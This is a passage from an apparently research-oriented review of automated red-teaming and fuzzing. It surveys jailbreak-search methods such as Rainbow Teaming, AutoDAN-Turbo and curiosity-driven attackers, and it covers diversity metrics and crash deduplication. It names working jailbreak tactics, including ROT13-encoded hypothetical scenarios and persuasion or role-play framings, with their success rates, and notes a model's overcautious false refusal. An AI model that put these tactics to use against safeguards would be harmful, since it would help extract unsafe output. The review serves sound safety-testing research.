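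After 2,000 rounds, about 92% of the prompts in the grid drew unsafe replies from Llama 2-chat 7B and Llama 3-Instruct 8B, two safety-trained models from Meta. For Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B, which have weaker safeguards, it was 98%. GPT-4 classified the replies as safe or unsafe, and it agreed with human raters about as often as they agreed with one another.

Some of these prompts exploited weaknesses that several models share. On average, the prompts succeeded about half as often on other models as on the one they were written for, but the rate varied widely. Prompts found by attacking Vicuna succeeded 93% of the time on Mistral, while those found by attacking Mistral succeeded 1% of the time on Llama 2. A search against a weak model may therefore reveal little about a stronger one.

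Samvelyan and colleagues also used the prompts for retraining. They ran the search 15 times against Llama 2-chat 7B to get 1,500 prompts, and trained the model to refuse those from 12 of the runs. Its failure rate on the 300 prompts from the other three runs fell from 92% to 0.3%, with hardly any loss of general ability. But when they ran the whole search again on the retrained model, 39% of the new prompts succeeded. The 39% is a better measure of the retrained model's safety, because the 300 prompts came from the same process as the training data, and a real attacker would adapt. However, the second search used the same 100 cells as the first.

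The method also works with other grids. One experiment searched for trivia questions that a small model would get wrong, using topic, question word and length as descriptors. The judge identified wrong answers by comparing the small model's answers with a larger model's. This resembles differential testing and, like it, misses mistakes that both models share.

### Every find lands in a named cell

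Samvelyan and colleagues describe Rainbow Teaming as open-ended because it builds later finds from earlier ones. It meets only part of the definition in the first section, which also requires that a search have no fixed target failure. People chose the ten harms and ten styles before the search began, so it targets only those ten harms.

The search could still find something unlisted, because the mutator is a language model and may not follow its instructions exactly. Suppose it writes a misspelled prompt about fraud, and the prompt works because of an obscure flaw in how the target splits words into tokens. If the judge prefers the resulting reply, the prompt goes into the grid under "fraud" and "misspellings", with no record that the cause was new. A person could read all 100 prompts and notice it, but only if it is still in the grid. Each cell holds one prompt, so a more effective example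 of ordinary misspelling would replace it.

The way researchers count successes can also hide unlisted harms. Samvelyan and colleagues used a second classifier, Llama Guard, which counts an attack as successful only if the reply does the kind of harm named in the attack's row. A prompt aimed at fraud that made the model reveal private data would count as a failed attack.

Samvelyan and colleagues list the "pre-defined and fixed" categories as a limitation and suggest that future work could discover categories automatically.

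### Filling the grid more thoroughly

In *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming*, Wang, Xue and colleagues (2025) train their attackers instead of altering prompts one at a time. Their grid crosses 14 risk categories from Llama Guard with 11 attack styles, Rainbow Teaming's ten plus plain requests. Four attackers share the 154 cells. Every 400 training steps, the system tests which styles each attacker produces most and reassigns the styles accordingly.

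An attacker is told which cell to aim for, and its reward is the average, over the target's replies, of three probabilities multiplied together:

reward = P(reply is in the right category) × P(prompt is in the right style) × P(reply is unsafe)

If a prompt is supposed to use slang and the classifiers put all three probabilities at 0.9, the reward is 0.73. Another prompt might be just as harmful but use a method that isn't among the 11 styles. If the style classifier then divides its probability evenly between the styles, the second factor falls to 1/11 and the reward to 0.07. If the classifier instead misclassifies the new method as a listed one, the reward is higher but the label is wrong. Rainbow Teaming never targets unlisted styles, whereas this reward can train the attackers to avoid them.

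The method filled 96% to 98% of the grid's cells on three target models, compared with 40% to 66% for Rainbow Teaming. The comparison is somewhat uneven, because Rainbow Teaming started from a raw set of prompts while the trained attackers learned from an improved version of it. Simply fine-tuning an attacker on the improved set filled 57% to 83% of the cells, depending on the fine-tuning method. A filled cell also doesn't necessarily contain a reliable attack. On Llama 3.1 8B, the average probability of an unsafe reply across the filled cells works out to about 0.69.

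Wang and colleagues are right that the same algorithm would work with other lists of categories, but someone would still have to write them.

*Quality-Diversity Evolution for Discovering Diverse Vulnerabilities in LLM Safety* (Mitra, 2026) gives the search even less freedom. The search alters only a short description, such as "hypothetical scenario, in ROT13" (a cipher that shifts each letter 13 places), and templates turn this into a prompt. Six strategies, six encodings and six ranges of length combine to give 216 cells, of which the search filled 36.

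This makes the results easy to read. Hypothetical scenarios in ROT13 worked against GPT-4o-mini, for instance, while no prompt got worse than an ambiguous reply from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But Mitra took the six strategies from published attacks, so the search can only find which combinations of known techniques work. A search is also hardly necessary, because strategy and encoding make only 36 pairs, and a run of 30 generations with 30 prompts each could test every pair 25 times. Mouret and Clune point out that MAP-Elites is unnecessary if one can move directly from cell to cell, since one could then try them all.

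The oracle is also weak. It checks for phrases such as "I cannot", and every prompt contains the same generic placeholder instead of a real harmful request. Mitra checked 50 replies by hand and estimated that the oracle misclassified about 12%. The paper also reports successes with a score of 0.8, which isn't in the scoring rule in its method section. Its comparisons between models are therefore best treated as provisional.

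### Strategies that the search names itself

*AutoDAN-Turbo* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes a system for jailbreaking, which means getting a model to answer requests it was trained to refuse. The system isn't given a list of attack styles. It starts with no strategies and builds a library of them as it runs.

The attacker first tries any prompts it can generate, and a scoring model rates each reply. The system then takes two attempts from its log. If the second scored higher, the system gives both prompts to a summariser model, which describes and names the change. The system stores the name, the description and the prompt in a library of strategies. It also gives the summariser the strategies already in the library, to avoid duplicates.

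The system files each entry under the reply that came before the improvement. When the target later gives a similar reply, the system looks up the strategies filed there and passes those with the largest gains to the attacker. If none of them helped much, it tells the attacker to avoid them and come up with something else.

Liu and colleagues define a strategy as any added text that raises the score. This definition is appealing because it includes jailbreaking tricks that nobody has described before. The summariser's explanation is less trustworthy, since two prompts may differ in many ways and the system doesn't test which difference mattered. The only evidence is indirect and comes from whether the strategy succeeds on another request.

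With its best attacker, the system succeeded on an average of 57.7% of requests across eight target models, compared with 33.1% for Rainbow Teaming. However, the test used 400 specific harmful requests, and Samvelyan and colleagues, who developed Rainbow Teaming, had warned that it was poorly suited to producing a prompt for a particular behaviour.

The size of the library depended heavily on the attacker. It reached 73 strategies with Gemma 7B, 56 with Llama 3 70B and 21 with Llama 2 7B. Liu and colleagues then continued the search from the library of 21 with different attackers and targets. Llama 2 7B added no strategies against any of seven target models, while other attackers expanded the library to between 23 and 35. This suggests that the library had stopped growing because Llama 2 7B could not generate new strategies, even though the targets had other weaknesses.

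The strategy that Liu and colleagues present at the start of their paper looks like a variant of what people already knew. It combines an expert's endorsement with testimonials from ordinary users. Both are old persuasion techniques, and appeals to authority are one of Rainbow Teaming's columns. The search also missed some known strategies. When Liu and colleagues added seven published ones by hand, the success rate against GPT-4 Turbo rose from 88.5% to 93.4%.

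People still choose the harmful requests, the scoring model and the score at which an attack counts as a success. The search can therefore find new ways to cause the harms people have listed, but it can't find new harms.

*TreeTeaming* (2026), which attacks models that read images as well as text, asks more directly for new kinds of attack. It shows a language model a tree of all the strategies so far, with their success rates and usual ways of failing, and asks for one that is "conceptually distinct" and fills a gap between the branches. This should reduce repetition, but a strategy missing from the tree may already be well known elsewhere.

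### Tests that a model invents

The rows can grow too if a model decides what to test. Lu, Hu and Clune (2025), in *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*, call one model the scientist and the other the subject, and one model can play both parts. The search looks for surprising abilities as well as failures, and each round has four steps:

1. The scientist sees a random selection of earlier tasks.
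2. It proposes a new type of task as a small computer program, with instructions for the subject and a way to score the answer. It checks its own work and adjusts the difficulty.
3. The system finds the most similar earlier tasks, and the scientist decides whether the new one is "interestingly new" by comparison. If not, the system discards it.
4. The subject attempts the task several times. The system records a consistent success as a capability and a consistent failure as a failure mode.

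The third step resembles novelty search, except that a model's opinion of what is interesting takes the place of a distance formula.

With GPT-4o in both roles, 5,000 rounds produced 1,330 tasks at roughly ten cents each. Software sorted them into 25 clusters, including puzzles, programming and legal interpretation. Human raters considered 92.2% of the tasks clear and valid. GPT-4o judged the answers that had no simple check, and its verdicts mostly matched the raters'. It was more likely to pass a wrong answer than to fail a right one, so the search probably missed some failures.

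Some of the failures it found were odd. GPT-4o could solve a logic puzzle with 17 clues, but it failed to replace "dog" with "cat" when it also had to reverse the words of a sentence and capitalise them. Llama 3 8B, when it was the model being tested, got stuck in a loop on one puzzle and repeated the same few deductions until it ran out of space.

Lu and colleagues acknowledge that people already knew about such failures in smaller models, but call them genuine discoveries for GPT-4o because its training data ended in October 2023, before Llama 3 8B came out. GPT-4o therefore could not have read about that model's failures, but it may still have known about endless repetition as a kind of failure. By the first of the three questions, the loop was an instance of something already described. The search does better than most on the other two. Nobody built it to look for loops, and its scoring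 could register the unsolved puzzle without a rule about repetition, though someone still had to read the reply to see what had gone wrong.

People no longer write the categories, but the tasks still depend partly on which model acts as the scientist. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet took over as scientist, with GPT-4o still the subject, it produced 2,873 tasks in 46 clusters. Many of the tasks were much stranger than before, such as designing a language for a species that communicates by echolocation. Repeated runs with the same scientist produced similar collections of tasks. Lu and colleagues take this as a sign that the method gives a stable picture of the subject, but it could equally mean that each scientist tends to generate tasks on the same topics. Their suggestion of using several scientists together therefore seems sensible.

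Lu and colleagues also set the starting tasks (trivial ones, such as repeating a greeting), the scientist's instructions, the judge, and the format, a single written question and answer. The format matters most for unanticipated failures, because each task has its own definition of success. If the scoring program checked only the solution to a logic puzzle, a subject that solved it correctly and then urged the user to stop taking their medication would pass.

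## Why do automated searches keep returning the same easy failures?

An automated search can keep returning the same few failures even when it has no fixed list of harms to look for, a tendency known as collapse. Most searches build new inputs from earlier successes, and the most common successes are the easy ones, so effort concentrates where success is already likely. Fuzzers concentrate on certain paths through a program in this way, and models trained to attack a language model concentrate on certain prompts.

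### Common paths and shallow crashes

Suppose the fuzzer AFL mutates a valid image file, and 95 of every 100 changes break the file's header. The program rejects all of these files with an error message, so they follow the same short path through the code. AFL kept the first one as a seed because it took a branch that no earlier input had taken, and nearly every mutation of that seed also has a broken header. AFL ignores how common a path is, so it keeps mutating this seed anyway. This wastes effort because, as *Adaptive and AI-Augmented Security Testing* (2026) points out, vulnerabilities are often in code that ordinary inputs rarely run.

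An easy crash can also keep the fuzzer from reaching bugs later in the program. If the OPEN program from the second section crashed whenever the first byte was O, the fuzzer would report OAAA instead of adding it to the corpus. The program would stop before checking the second byte, so the fuzzer could report thousands of crashes without reaching the one that follows the check for N. Someone would have to fix the first bug before the fuzzer could find the second.

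Marcel Böhme and colleagues dealt with the common paths in AFLFast, a version of AFL that they published in 2016. It changes the power schedule, the rule that sets how many mutations each seed gets. *The Art, Science, and Engineering of Fuzzing* (2018) describes the rule, which in simplified form is:

mutations ∝ 2ˢ / f, up to a fixed limit

Here *s* is the number of times the fuzzer has already chosen the seed, and *f* is the number of inputs so far that took the same path. A new seed starts with a few mutations and gets more each time the fuzzer chooses it, unless its path turns out to be common. Suppose the fuzzer has chosen two seeds five times each, and 200,000 inputs have taken the first seed's path but only 100 have taken the second's. The second seed then gets 2,000 times as many mutations as the first, if the limit allows it.

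*Coverage Based Greybox Fuzzing as Markov Chain* reports that in 24-hour runs, AFLFast found six vulnerabilities about seven times faster than AFL and three more that AFL missed. Böhme and colleagues expected AFL to find those three too if it ran longer, so the gain was in speed.

The rule can also backfire. If every input takes the same path, *f* keeps growing and AFLFast generates hardly any new inputs. *A Feature-Oriented Corpus for Understanding, Evaluating and Improving Fuzz Testing* (2019) describes a program on which AFLFast pulled ahead of AFL after an hour but stopped finding new paths 46 minutes later, while AFL continued until it crashed the program.

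*MobFuzz* (2024) notes that later schedules, such as EcoFuzz and Entropic, also favour seeds according to the coverage they offer. This spreads the effort over more paths, but many rare paths can lead to the same missing length check.

### Four ways to generate attacks

Collapse is easier to see in language models, because anyone can read the prompts. Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, used one copy of DeepMind's Gopher model to write questions for a chatbot built on another. A classifier judged whether each reply was offensive. They compared four ways of generating the questions:

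| Method | How it works | Offensive replies | Variety of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | The model continues a list headed "List of questions to ask someone" | 3.7% | High |
| Few-shot | The list begins with five earlier questions, chosen to favour those that drew offensive replies | More than zero-shot | Similar to zero-shot |
| Supervised learning | The model trains on the zero-shot questions that drew offensive replies | Similar to few-shot | Lower than few-shot |
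| Reinforcement learning | The model trains with the classifier's score as its reward | Over 40% in the most successful version | 78% of questions contain the word "invisible" |

Reinforcement learning led the attacker to generate questions about what the chatbot would do if it were invisible, because these often drew offensive replies. The weakness was real, but one question would have been enough to reveal it. With a setting that kept the attacker closer to the original model, its questions were about as varied and effective as those written by paid human testers.

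The zero-shot method drew offensive replies less often, but it produced half a million different questions, and 18,444 of them drew such replies. Perez and colleagues then checked the replies to the same questions for a different failure, repeating 13 or more consecutive words from the training data, and found 1,709 cases. A set of questions mostly about invisibility would probably have been much less useful for this check.

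### Why the reward causes collapse

The setting that Perez and colleagues varied was the weight of a KL penalty, which discourages the attacker from moving too far from the model it started as. Let p₀(x) be the probability that the original model writes prompt *x*, and p(x) the probability that the trained attacker does. The KL divergence is the average of log(p(x)/p₀(x)) over the attacker's prompts. It is zero if training has changed nothing. With reward r(x) and penalty weight *b*, training tries to maximise

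J(p) = average of r(x) − b × KL(p, p₀)

To find the best attacker, define

p\*(x) = p₀(x) × exp(r(x)/b) / Z

where Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving this for r(x) and substituting the result into the first formula gives

J(p) = b log Z − b × KL(p, p\*)

The first term doesn't depend on the attacker, and the second is zero only when p and p\* are the same. The optimal attacker therefore samples each prompt in proportion to its original probability times exp(r(x)/b).

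Suppose the original model is equally likely to write two kinds of attack, one with a reward of 0.9 and the other with 0.6. Their ratio after training is exp(0.3/b):

| Sampling rule | Stronger to weaker attack | Share of weaker attack | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty, b = 0.05 | 403 to 1 | 0.2% | 0.90 |
| KL penalty, b = 0.3 | 2.7 to 1 | 27% | 0.82 |
| In proportion to reward | 1.5 to 1 | 40% | 0.78 |

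With the weak penalty, only two or three prompts in a thousand would be of the weaker kind, even though that kind earns two-thirds as much reward as the other. A stronger penalty makes the weaker kind more common but lowers the average reward.

The penalty doesn't help find unfamiliar attacks. Suppose the original model writes a rare kind of attack a million times less often than an ordinary kind, but the rare kind earns a reward of 1.0 and the ordinary kind 0.9. At b = 0.05, training makes the rare kind only 7.4 times more likely relative to the ordinary kind, so ordinary attacks still outnumber rare ones by about 135,000 to one. A stronger penalty would make the rare kind even rarer.

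In practice, collapse can be worse than the formula predicts. By the formula, two equally effective attacks should stay equally likely, but training can only reinforce prompts that the attacker has already tried. Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024) explain in *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* that once the attacker finds a few effective prompts, training reinforces those, and the attacker misses others that would work just as well.

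### Remedies and what they cost

Hong and colleagues first tried increasing the KL penalty, which made the prompts more varied but less effective. No weight they tried made the prompts both varied and effective. Sampling more randomly from the attacker also helped, but not enough.

Their own remedy is a curiosity reward. The attacker is still rewarded for toxic replies, but it also gets a reward for prompts that share few phrases with its earlier ones and differ from them in meaning, plus a small bonus for randomness. In the example above, the weaker attack would get the higher total reward once repetition had pushed the stronger attack's novelty reward more than 0.3 below that of the weaker one. When the task was to continue a film review, the curious attacker drew about as many toxic replies as ordinary reinforcement learning, with much greater variety. Against two models tuned to follow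 instructions, it drew more toxic replies than ordinary reinforcement learning did. The main drawback is that someone has to tune the weight of the novelty rewards so that they don't overwhelm the reward for success.

Generative flow networks, or GFlowNets, are meant to sample in proportion to reward, which would give the ratio of 1.5 to 1 in the table. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Learning diverse attacks on large language models for robust red-teaming*, trained attackers this way, but their reward raises the toxicity score to the power 1/β, with an adjustable β. The ratio is therefore 1.5 to 1 only if β is 1. At β = 0.1, which they also tried, it is 58 to 1. A KL-penalised attacker whose reward is the logarithm of toxicity would have the same ratio if *b* equalled β. So GFlowNets still require a choice between variety and success, though their training also revisits prompts found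 earlier, which should make the attacker less likely to forget an attack that works.

The GFlowNet attacker's prompts against Gemma-2b-it, a small safety-trained model from Google, were varied, but only 11.6% of them drew toxic replies. Lee and colleagues suspect that successes against such models are too rare to guide the training well, so they added a second stage. They collected every sufficiently toxic and natural-sounding prompt from the first stage and trained a fresh copy of the original attacker model on them, giving each equal weight. This raised the success rate to 85.2%. In a similar experiment on a Llama 2 model, the first stage took almost 42 hours and the second about two, while ordinary reinforcement learning took more than five days.

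Ordinary reinforcement learning did even better on Gemma-2b-it, succeeding 98.5% of the time, but it had settled on almost identical prompts. These never worked on nine of the ten other models that Lee and colleagues tried, whereas prompts from the two-stage method worked between 23% and 77% of the time on all ten. The two-stage method's lower success rate on the original target is a small drawback for anyone looking for weaknesses that models share.

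*Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (Beutel, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) separates the choice of goals from the attacks. A language model first writes thousands of goals, each with a question for judging success, such as whether a reply urges daily exercise. The attacker then makes several attempts at each goal and gets a higher reward for attempts that differ from earlier ones. Before comparing prompts, the method removes the part of each prompt's numerical representation that reflects its goal, so that the attacker is rewarded for varying its tactics. The method also penalises long prompts, because an attacker can make its prompts look more varied just by adding irrelevant text.

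They tested these methods at OpenAI by trying to get unsafe replies from GPT-4 Turbo. In the results below, diversity is the average distance between prompts, and style diversity is the same distance with the goals removed:

| Method | Success rate | Diversity | Style diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting without training | 1% | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 96% | 0.02 | 0.05 |
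| Curiosity rewards | 69% | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Generated goals, single attempt | 89% | 0.11 | 0.31 |
| Generated goals, several attempts, style reward | 79% | 0.14 | 0.48 |

The full method's success rate was 17 percentage points lower than that of ordinary reinforcement learning, but its diversity was seven times as high. Results varied a lot between training runs, especially with curiosity rewards.

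The success rates are also misleading because they count any reply that OpenAI's moderation filter flagged, whether or not it met the goal. The full method met the goals' own criteria only 3% of the time. The reward averaged the filter score and the goal score, so the attacker could get half of it by setting off the filter and ignoring the goal. It largely learned to do this, which is another form of collapse onto the easier half of the task.

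The same method did better at prompt injection, where meeting the goal was the only measure of success. It succeeded 35% of the time, compared with 2% for prompting alone, and its prompts were almost as diverse.

Among the results from 2025 and 2026, the grid-based attackers of Wang and colleagues, which also use GFlowNet training, reached the highest coverage. Their experiments measured collapse directly. Before reinforcement learning, the attacker's prompts filled 60%, 69% and 73% of the grid on three target models. After ordinary reinforcement learning, they filled 58%, 58% and 68%, although the average harm score in the filled cells had risen. GFlowNet training alone raised coverage to between 74% and 80%, still well short of the full method. The full method also took 48 hours instead of 112, because the attackers could train in parallel.

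### New mechanisms or new wordings?

Most of the measured gains could come from new wordings alone. Beutel and colleagues found that the curiosity-driven attacks scored reasonably well for diversity but looked "fairly uniform to the human eye". They also describe two prompts that both asked for a satirical opinion piece recommending violence or abuse, but against different victims. A measure that compares topics would count these as different, even though they use the same trick. The style reward is a sensible attempt to fix this, but two prompts can differ in style and still exploit the same weakness.

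Wang and colleagues come closer to measuring variety in attack methods, but their attack styles were all known beforehand. None of these four projects bases its claims on a previously unknown mechanism. Their results are still useful for defence. When Lee and colleagues retrained Gemma-2b-it to refuse the varied prompts, the model also resisted attacks from the other reinforcement-learning methods. Models retrained on those methods' prompts remained vulnerable to the varied prompts.

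The remedies may even steer a search away from strange attacks. Lee and colleagues multiply the toxicity score by the original model's estimate of how natural the prompt is, since simple filters can block gibberish. In one of their examples, three prompts had nearly equal toxicity scores, but the two longer, clumsier ones earned a much lower total reward than the short, plain one. An attack written in a cipher would probably earn a low reward too. Favoring natural prompts makes sense when the aim is to imitate ordinary users, but an unfamiliar failure mechanism may well need an unnatural prompt to trigger it.

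Hong and colleagues found an odd kind of failure but counted it as toxicity. They reported 196 prompts that drew toxic replies from Llama 2's 7B chat model, which had produced none on a standard test. The examples in their paper are innocent questions with peculiar answers. Asked about playing college football, the model replied that it "is not a real or possible activity", and the classifier gave this reply a 51% probability of being toxic. When Lee and colleagues tried the curiosity method on the same model with a different classifier, they got no toxic replies. The football reply is false and overcautious rather than toxic, but the toxicity score doesn't show this.

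## How can the novelty and diversity of discovered failures be measured?

A search can do well on one of three measures and badly on the others: the number of distinct failures it finds, how much they differ from one another, and how much they differ from failures already known. For example, a fuzzer might find nine buffer overflows in nine unrelated parts of a program. These are distinct failures, but they are much alike, and programmers have known about such bugs for decades. If an attacker model writes a thousand prompts that all use one trick nobody has seen before, it has found a new kind of failure, but only one, with no variety.

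### Counting distinct failures

Thousands of crashing inputs may come from one bug, so AFL counts a crash as unique only if the run took an edge that no earlier crash had taken, or missed an edge that every earlier crash had taken. This still overcounts bugs. If a program takes a separate branch for inputs that begin with "a" and then crashes on every input, AFL counts two unique crashes for one bug.

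Klees and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Fuzz Testing*, measured how much AFL's rule for identifying unique crashes overcounts bugs in cxxfilt, a small utility that decodes names in compiled C++ programs. They collected 57,142 crashing inputs from AFL and AFLFast that the rule classed as unique, then ran each one on 812 later versions of the program. If the same fix stopped two inputs from crashing the program, they counted both as the same bug. Nearly all the inputs triggered one of nine bugs.

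That ratio of over 6,000 to one somewhat overstates AFL's overcounting, because AFL removes duplicates only within a run and the total adds up many 24-hour runs. But the overcounting also distorts comparisons between fuzzers. AFLFast found significantly more "unique" crashes than AFL, though its lead in actual bugs was small and not statistically significant.

Stack hashing, another common method, groups crashes by the functions that were active when the program crashed. Using the three most recent functions, Klees and colleagues got 595 groups for the nine bugs, an average of about 66 per bug. This is much closer to the true count, but about 16% of the groups mixed crashes from different bugs. One bug had only two crashing inputs, and both were grouped with crashes from other bugs. A tester who kept one input per group could easily have discarded that bug without knowing it existed. For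 anyone looking for unfamiliar failures, missing a bug is worse than counting it many times.

The place where a program crashes is an unreliable guide to the cause. *To Infinity, and Beyond (Coverage)* (Hazimeh, 2024) illustrates this with two short functions. The first joins two pieces of text but reserves one byte too few, and it crashes on either of two lines, depending on whether the second piece is empty. The second has two bugs, a missing check that memory was available and a loop that runs too far, and both cause a crash on the same line. *The Art, Science, and Engineering of Fuzzing* also lists semantics-aware methods, which try to recover the cause from the program's state, but according to Hazimeh, tracing data back through a large program is often impractical.

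Hazimeh's thesis describes an alternative called Igor. To cut code unrelated to the crash from each run, Igor mutates the crashing input and keeps versions that execute less code but still crash the program at the same place. It then turns each shortened run into a graph of the steps the program took and groups similar graphs. It tries several numbers of groups and picks the number that separates the crashes most cleanly.

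Igor processed a sample of the 254,000 crashing inputs in the test data, which came from 39 bugs. It grouped crashes more accurately than the stack-based methods in 90% of the experiments, but it didn't always get the number of bugs right. It sorted crashes from eight bugs in the program xmllint into 14 groups, or 18 when it had more time to shorten the runs. In pdftoppm it merged three bugs into two groups.

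Newer tools use language models to compare crash reports. *GPTrace* (2025) compares stack traces and AddressSanitizer reports, while *Stack Trace-Based Crash Deduplication with Transformer Adaptation* (2025) describes a system that uses only stack traces. Such tools should be good at matching familiar crashes whose reports differ slightly. But they may well group a crash that has an unfamiliar cause with familiar ones if its report looks ordinary.

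Testers can count the bugs found exactly if they know every bug in advance. In *Magma*, Hazimeh, Herrera and Payer (2020) put 118 known bugs back into seven real programs and gave each bug a check that reports when an input triggers it. This allows a fair comparison of fuzzers, but it doesn't count any unknown bugs they find.

### Measuring variety

Researchers usually measure the variety of attacks on language models from the text of the prompts. One measure, self-BLEU, adapts BLEU, a machine translation score that measures how many of a text's short word sequences also appear in a set of reference texts. Self-BLEU scores each prompt against the search's other prompts, so a low score means the prompts share few phrases.

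Embedding distance is meant to compare meanings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model assigns to a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. If u and v are the embeddings of two prompts, the usual distance between them is

d(u, v) = 1 − (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

The distance between two prompts is zero if their lists of numbers point in the same direction. Researchers typically average this distance over all pairs of prompts, as Beutel and colleagues did for OpenAI's attackers.

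An average distance is hard to interpret. In a large collection with ten equally common and completely unrelated kinds of attack, it is about 0.90. With twenty kinds it is about 0.95, although the variety has doubled. Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, proposed a measure that behaves more like a count. The user chooses a similarity function that gives 1 for identical items and, in the simplest case, 0 for unrelated ones. The similarities between all *n* items form a matrix K. If λ₁ to λₙ are the eigenvalues of K/n, which are never negative and always add up to 1, then

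Vendi Score = exp(−Σ λᵢ log λᵢ)

The sum, with its minus sign, is the entropy of the eigenvalues, and 0 log 0 counts as 0.

Take four attacks, where A and A′ are duplicates, B and B′ are duplicates, and the two pairs are unrelated:

| | A | A′ | B | B′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A′ | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B′ | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

After division by four, each block of ones has the eigenvalues ½ and 0. The entropy is −(½ log ½ + ½ log ½) = log 2, so the score is exp(log 2) = 2. Four prompts thus count as two attacks, as they should. Other collections of four give these results, with distance taken as one minus similarity:

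| Collection | Eigenvalues of K/4 | Vendi Score | Average distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four copies of one attack | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Two unrelated attacks, two copies of each | ½, ½, 0, 0 | 2 | 0.67 |
| Two unrelated attacks, three copies of one | ¾, ¼, 0, 0 | 1.75 | 0.50 |
| Two attacks with similarity 0.5, two copies of each | ¾, ¼, 0, 0 | 1.75 | 0.33 |
| Four unrelated attacks | ¼, ¼, ¼, ¼ | 4 | 1 |

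A diversity score of 1.75 for two attacks can mean that one is more common than the other or that they are partly alike. In *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026) separate three properties that such scores combine: variety (how many kinds there are), balance (how evenly the items are spread across them) and disparity (how different the kinds are). They tested 21 embedding-based measures on collections of 10,000 items, changing one property at a time. Average pairwise distance, the most popular measure, did worse than several others on all three properties, and Graph Entropy did best overall. Disparity was the hardest property to detect. Their real texts came from Wikipedia and differed by topic, so the ranking may not hold for attacks that differ by mechanism.

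The Vendi Score depends on how evenly items are spread across kinds, which is a particular problem when the aim is to find something new. Suppose two cxxfilt crashes have similarity 1 if they come from the same bug and 0 otherwise. The crashes from the nine bugs that Klees and colleagues identified then have a Vendi Score of only 3.0, because three of the bugs account for 98% of the inputs. Even with a perfect similarity function, a collection with 999 copies of an old attack and one unprecedented attack scores 1.008, so the most important item hardly affects the score.

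In practice, the similarity function can misjudge how alike two prompts are. Self-BLEU would rate "Pretend you are a pirate and insult me" and "My grandmother used to read me rude limericks, so please play her part" as varied because they have no two-word phrase in common, even though both rely on role play. It would rate "Repeat the word poem forever" and "Repeat the word poem backwards" as near-duplicates because they share three of their four two-word phrases. Yet the first might make a model recite its training data, while the second might only make it misspell a word.

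Embeddings handle paraphrases better, but they would probably still place the pirate far from the grandmother. Wang and colleagues warn that varied embeddings don't necessarily mean varied attack styles or harms. Friedman and Dieng sensibly let the user define similarity, but most of the difficulty lies in writing a formula for "uses the same mechanism".

A comparison based on fixes, like the one for cxxfilt, gets closer to the mechanism behind each failure. Language model failures rarely have such separate fixes, because retraining a model to refuse one prompt can change its replies to many others. Retraining can still serve as a rough test. If a model retrained to refuse one set of prompts still fails on another set, the second set probably exploits a different weakness. Lee and colleagues' varied prompts passed this test, because they still worked on models retrained against other methods'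 attacks. This seems better evidence of variety than any score computed from the prompts' wording, although the retraining may have been too narrow to cover paraphrases.

### Estimating what remains unseen

A search that has found nine kinds of failure may have missed one or a hundred. Ecologists have a similar problem when they survey insects in a rain forest, where most species are rare and no survey catches them all. Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, applied their statistics to fuzzing by treating each test as an insect and each kind of behaviour as a species. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next test will show a new kind is

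P(new kind) ≈ f₁ / n

where *n* is the number of tests so far and f₁ is the number of kinds that have appeared exactly once. If six kinds have appeared once in 10,000 tests, the chance is about 6/10,000, or 0.0006. One would expect to wait about 1,700 tests for the next new kind.

To see why this works, imagine shuffling the 10,000 tests. The last test in the shuffled order shows something new only if no other test showed the same kind, which is true of exactly six tests. The chance that one of those six comes last is therefore 0.0006, and the next test should have nearly the same chance of showing something new. In symbols, if kind *i* has probability *pᵢ* on each test, the average value of f₁/n is

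Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹

This is exactly the chance that test *n* shows a kind that the previous n − 1 tests missed.

In Böhme's main example, AFL ran 63.6 million tests on the image library libjpeg-turbo in twelve hours without a crash. Tests counted as the same kind if they took the same path through the program and either all crashed or all did not. Since 447 paths had appeared only once, the estimated chance that the next test would take a new path was about seven in a million. After a full day, it was below one in a million. A first crash would also count as a new kind, so the estimate is an upper limit on the chance that the next test will crash the program. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) recommends the method for testing campaigns that have found no errors.

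A related formula estimates the number of unseen kinds as f₁²/(2f₂), where f₁ and f₂ are the numbers of kinds that have appeared exactly once and exactly twice. After a day, 95 paths had appeared once and 42 twice, which suggests about 107 unseen paths and a total of about 5,200. AFL had found 5,392 paths by the end of the week, so the estimate was somewhat low.

These estimates assume that every test is an independent draw from the same source. AFL breaks this assumption whenever it adds a seed. Böhme still found the estimates reasonably accurate in experiments on six programs, totaling 8.2 months of fuzzing, with exceptions early in a run. Ten minutes into the libjpeg-turbo test, for example, AFL had covered 70.5% of the code. The forecast for five minutes later was 71.7%, but AFL reached 83.3%.

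Collapse can make the estimate misleadingly low. Once an attacker model writes almost nothing but questions about being invisible, few kinds of failure appear only once, and the estimate falls towards zero even though the target may have many other weaknesses. The estimate covers only what this attacker is likely to produce. Böhme makes the same point about AFL, whose seeds and mutations determine which inputs the statistics apply to.

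The estimate also leaves out failures that the oracle cannot detect and new mechanisms that the classifier cannot tell apart from known ones. It depends, too, on how finely the classifier separates kinds. Suppose a search has collected 10,000 harmful replies. If the classifier sorts them into Llama Guard's 14 categories of harm, and every category has come up at least twice, f₁ and the estimate are both 0. If it treats each differently worded reply as its own kind, and no two replies match, f₁ is 10,000 and the estimate for the same replies is 1. A figure like 0.0006 therefore means little unless one knows how the classifier separates kinds.

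### New compared with what?

None of these measures compares a failure with what people already know. The most obvious way to do that is to check the failure against a taxonomy, but taxonomies lag behind discoveries and tend to make new kinds of failure look like known ones. A classifier that must choose from a fixed list will give every failure one of the listed labels, and a label such as "role play" is broad enough to cover many mechanisms. An "other" category helps only if someone reads the failures assigned to it.

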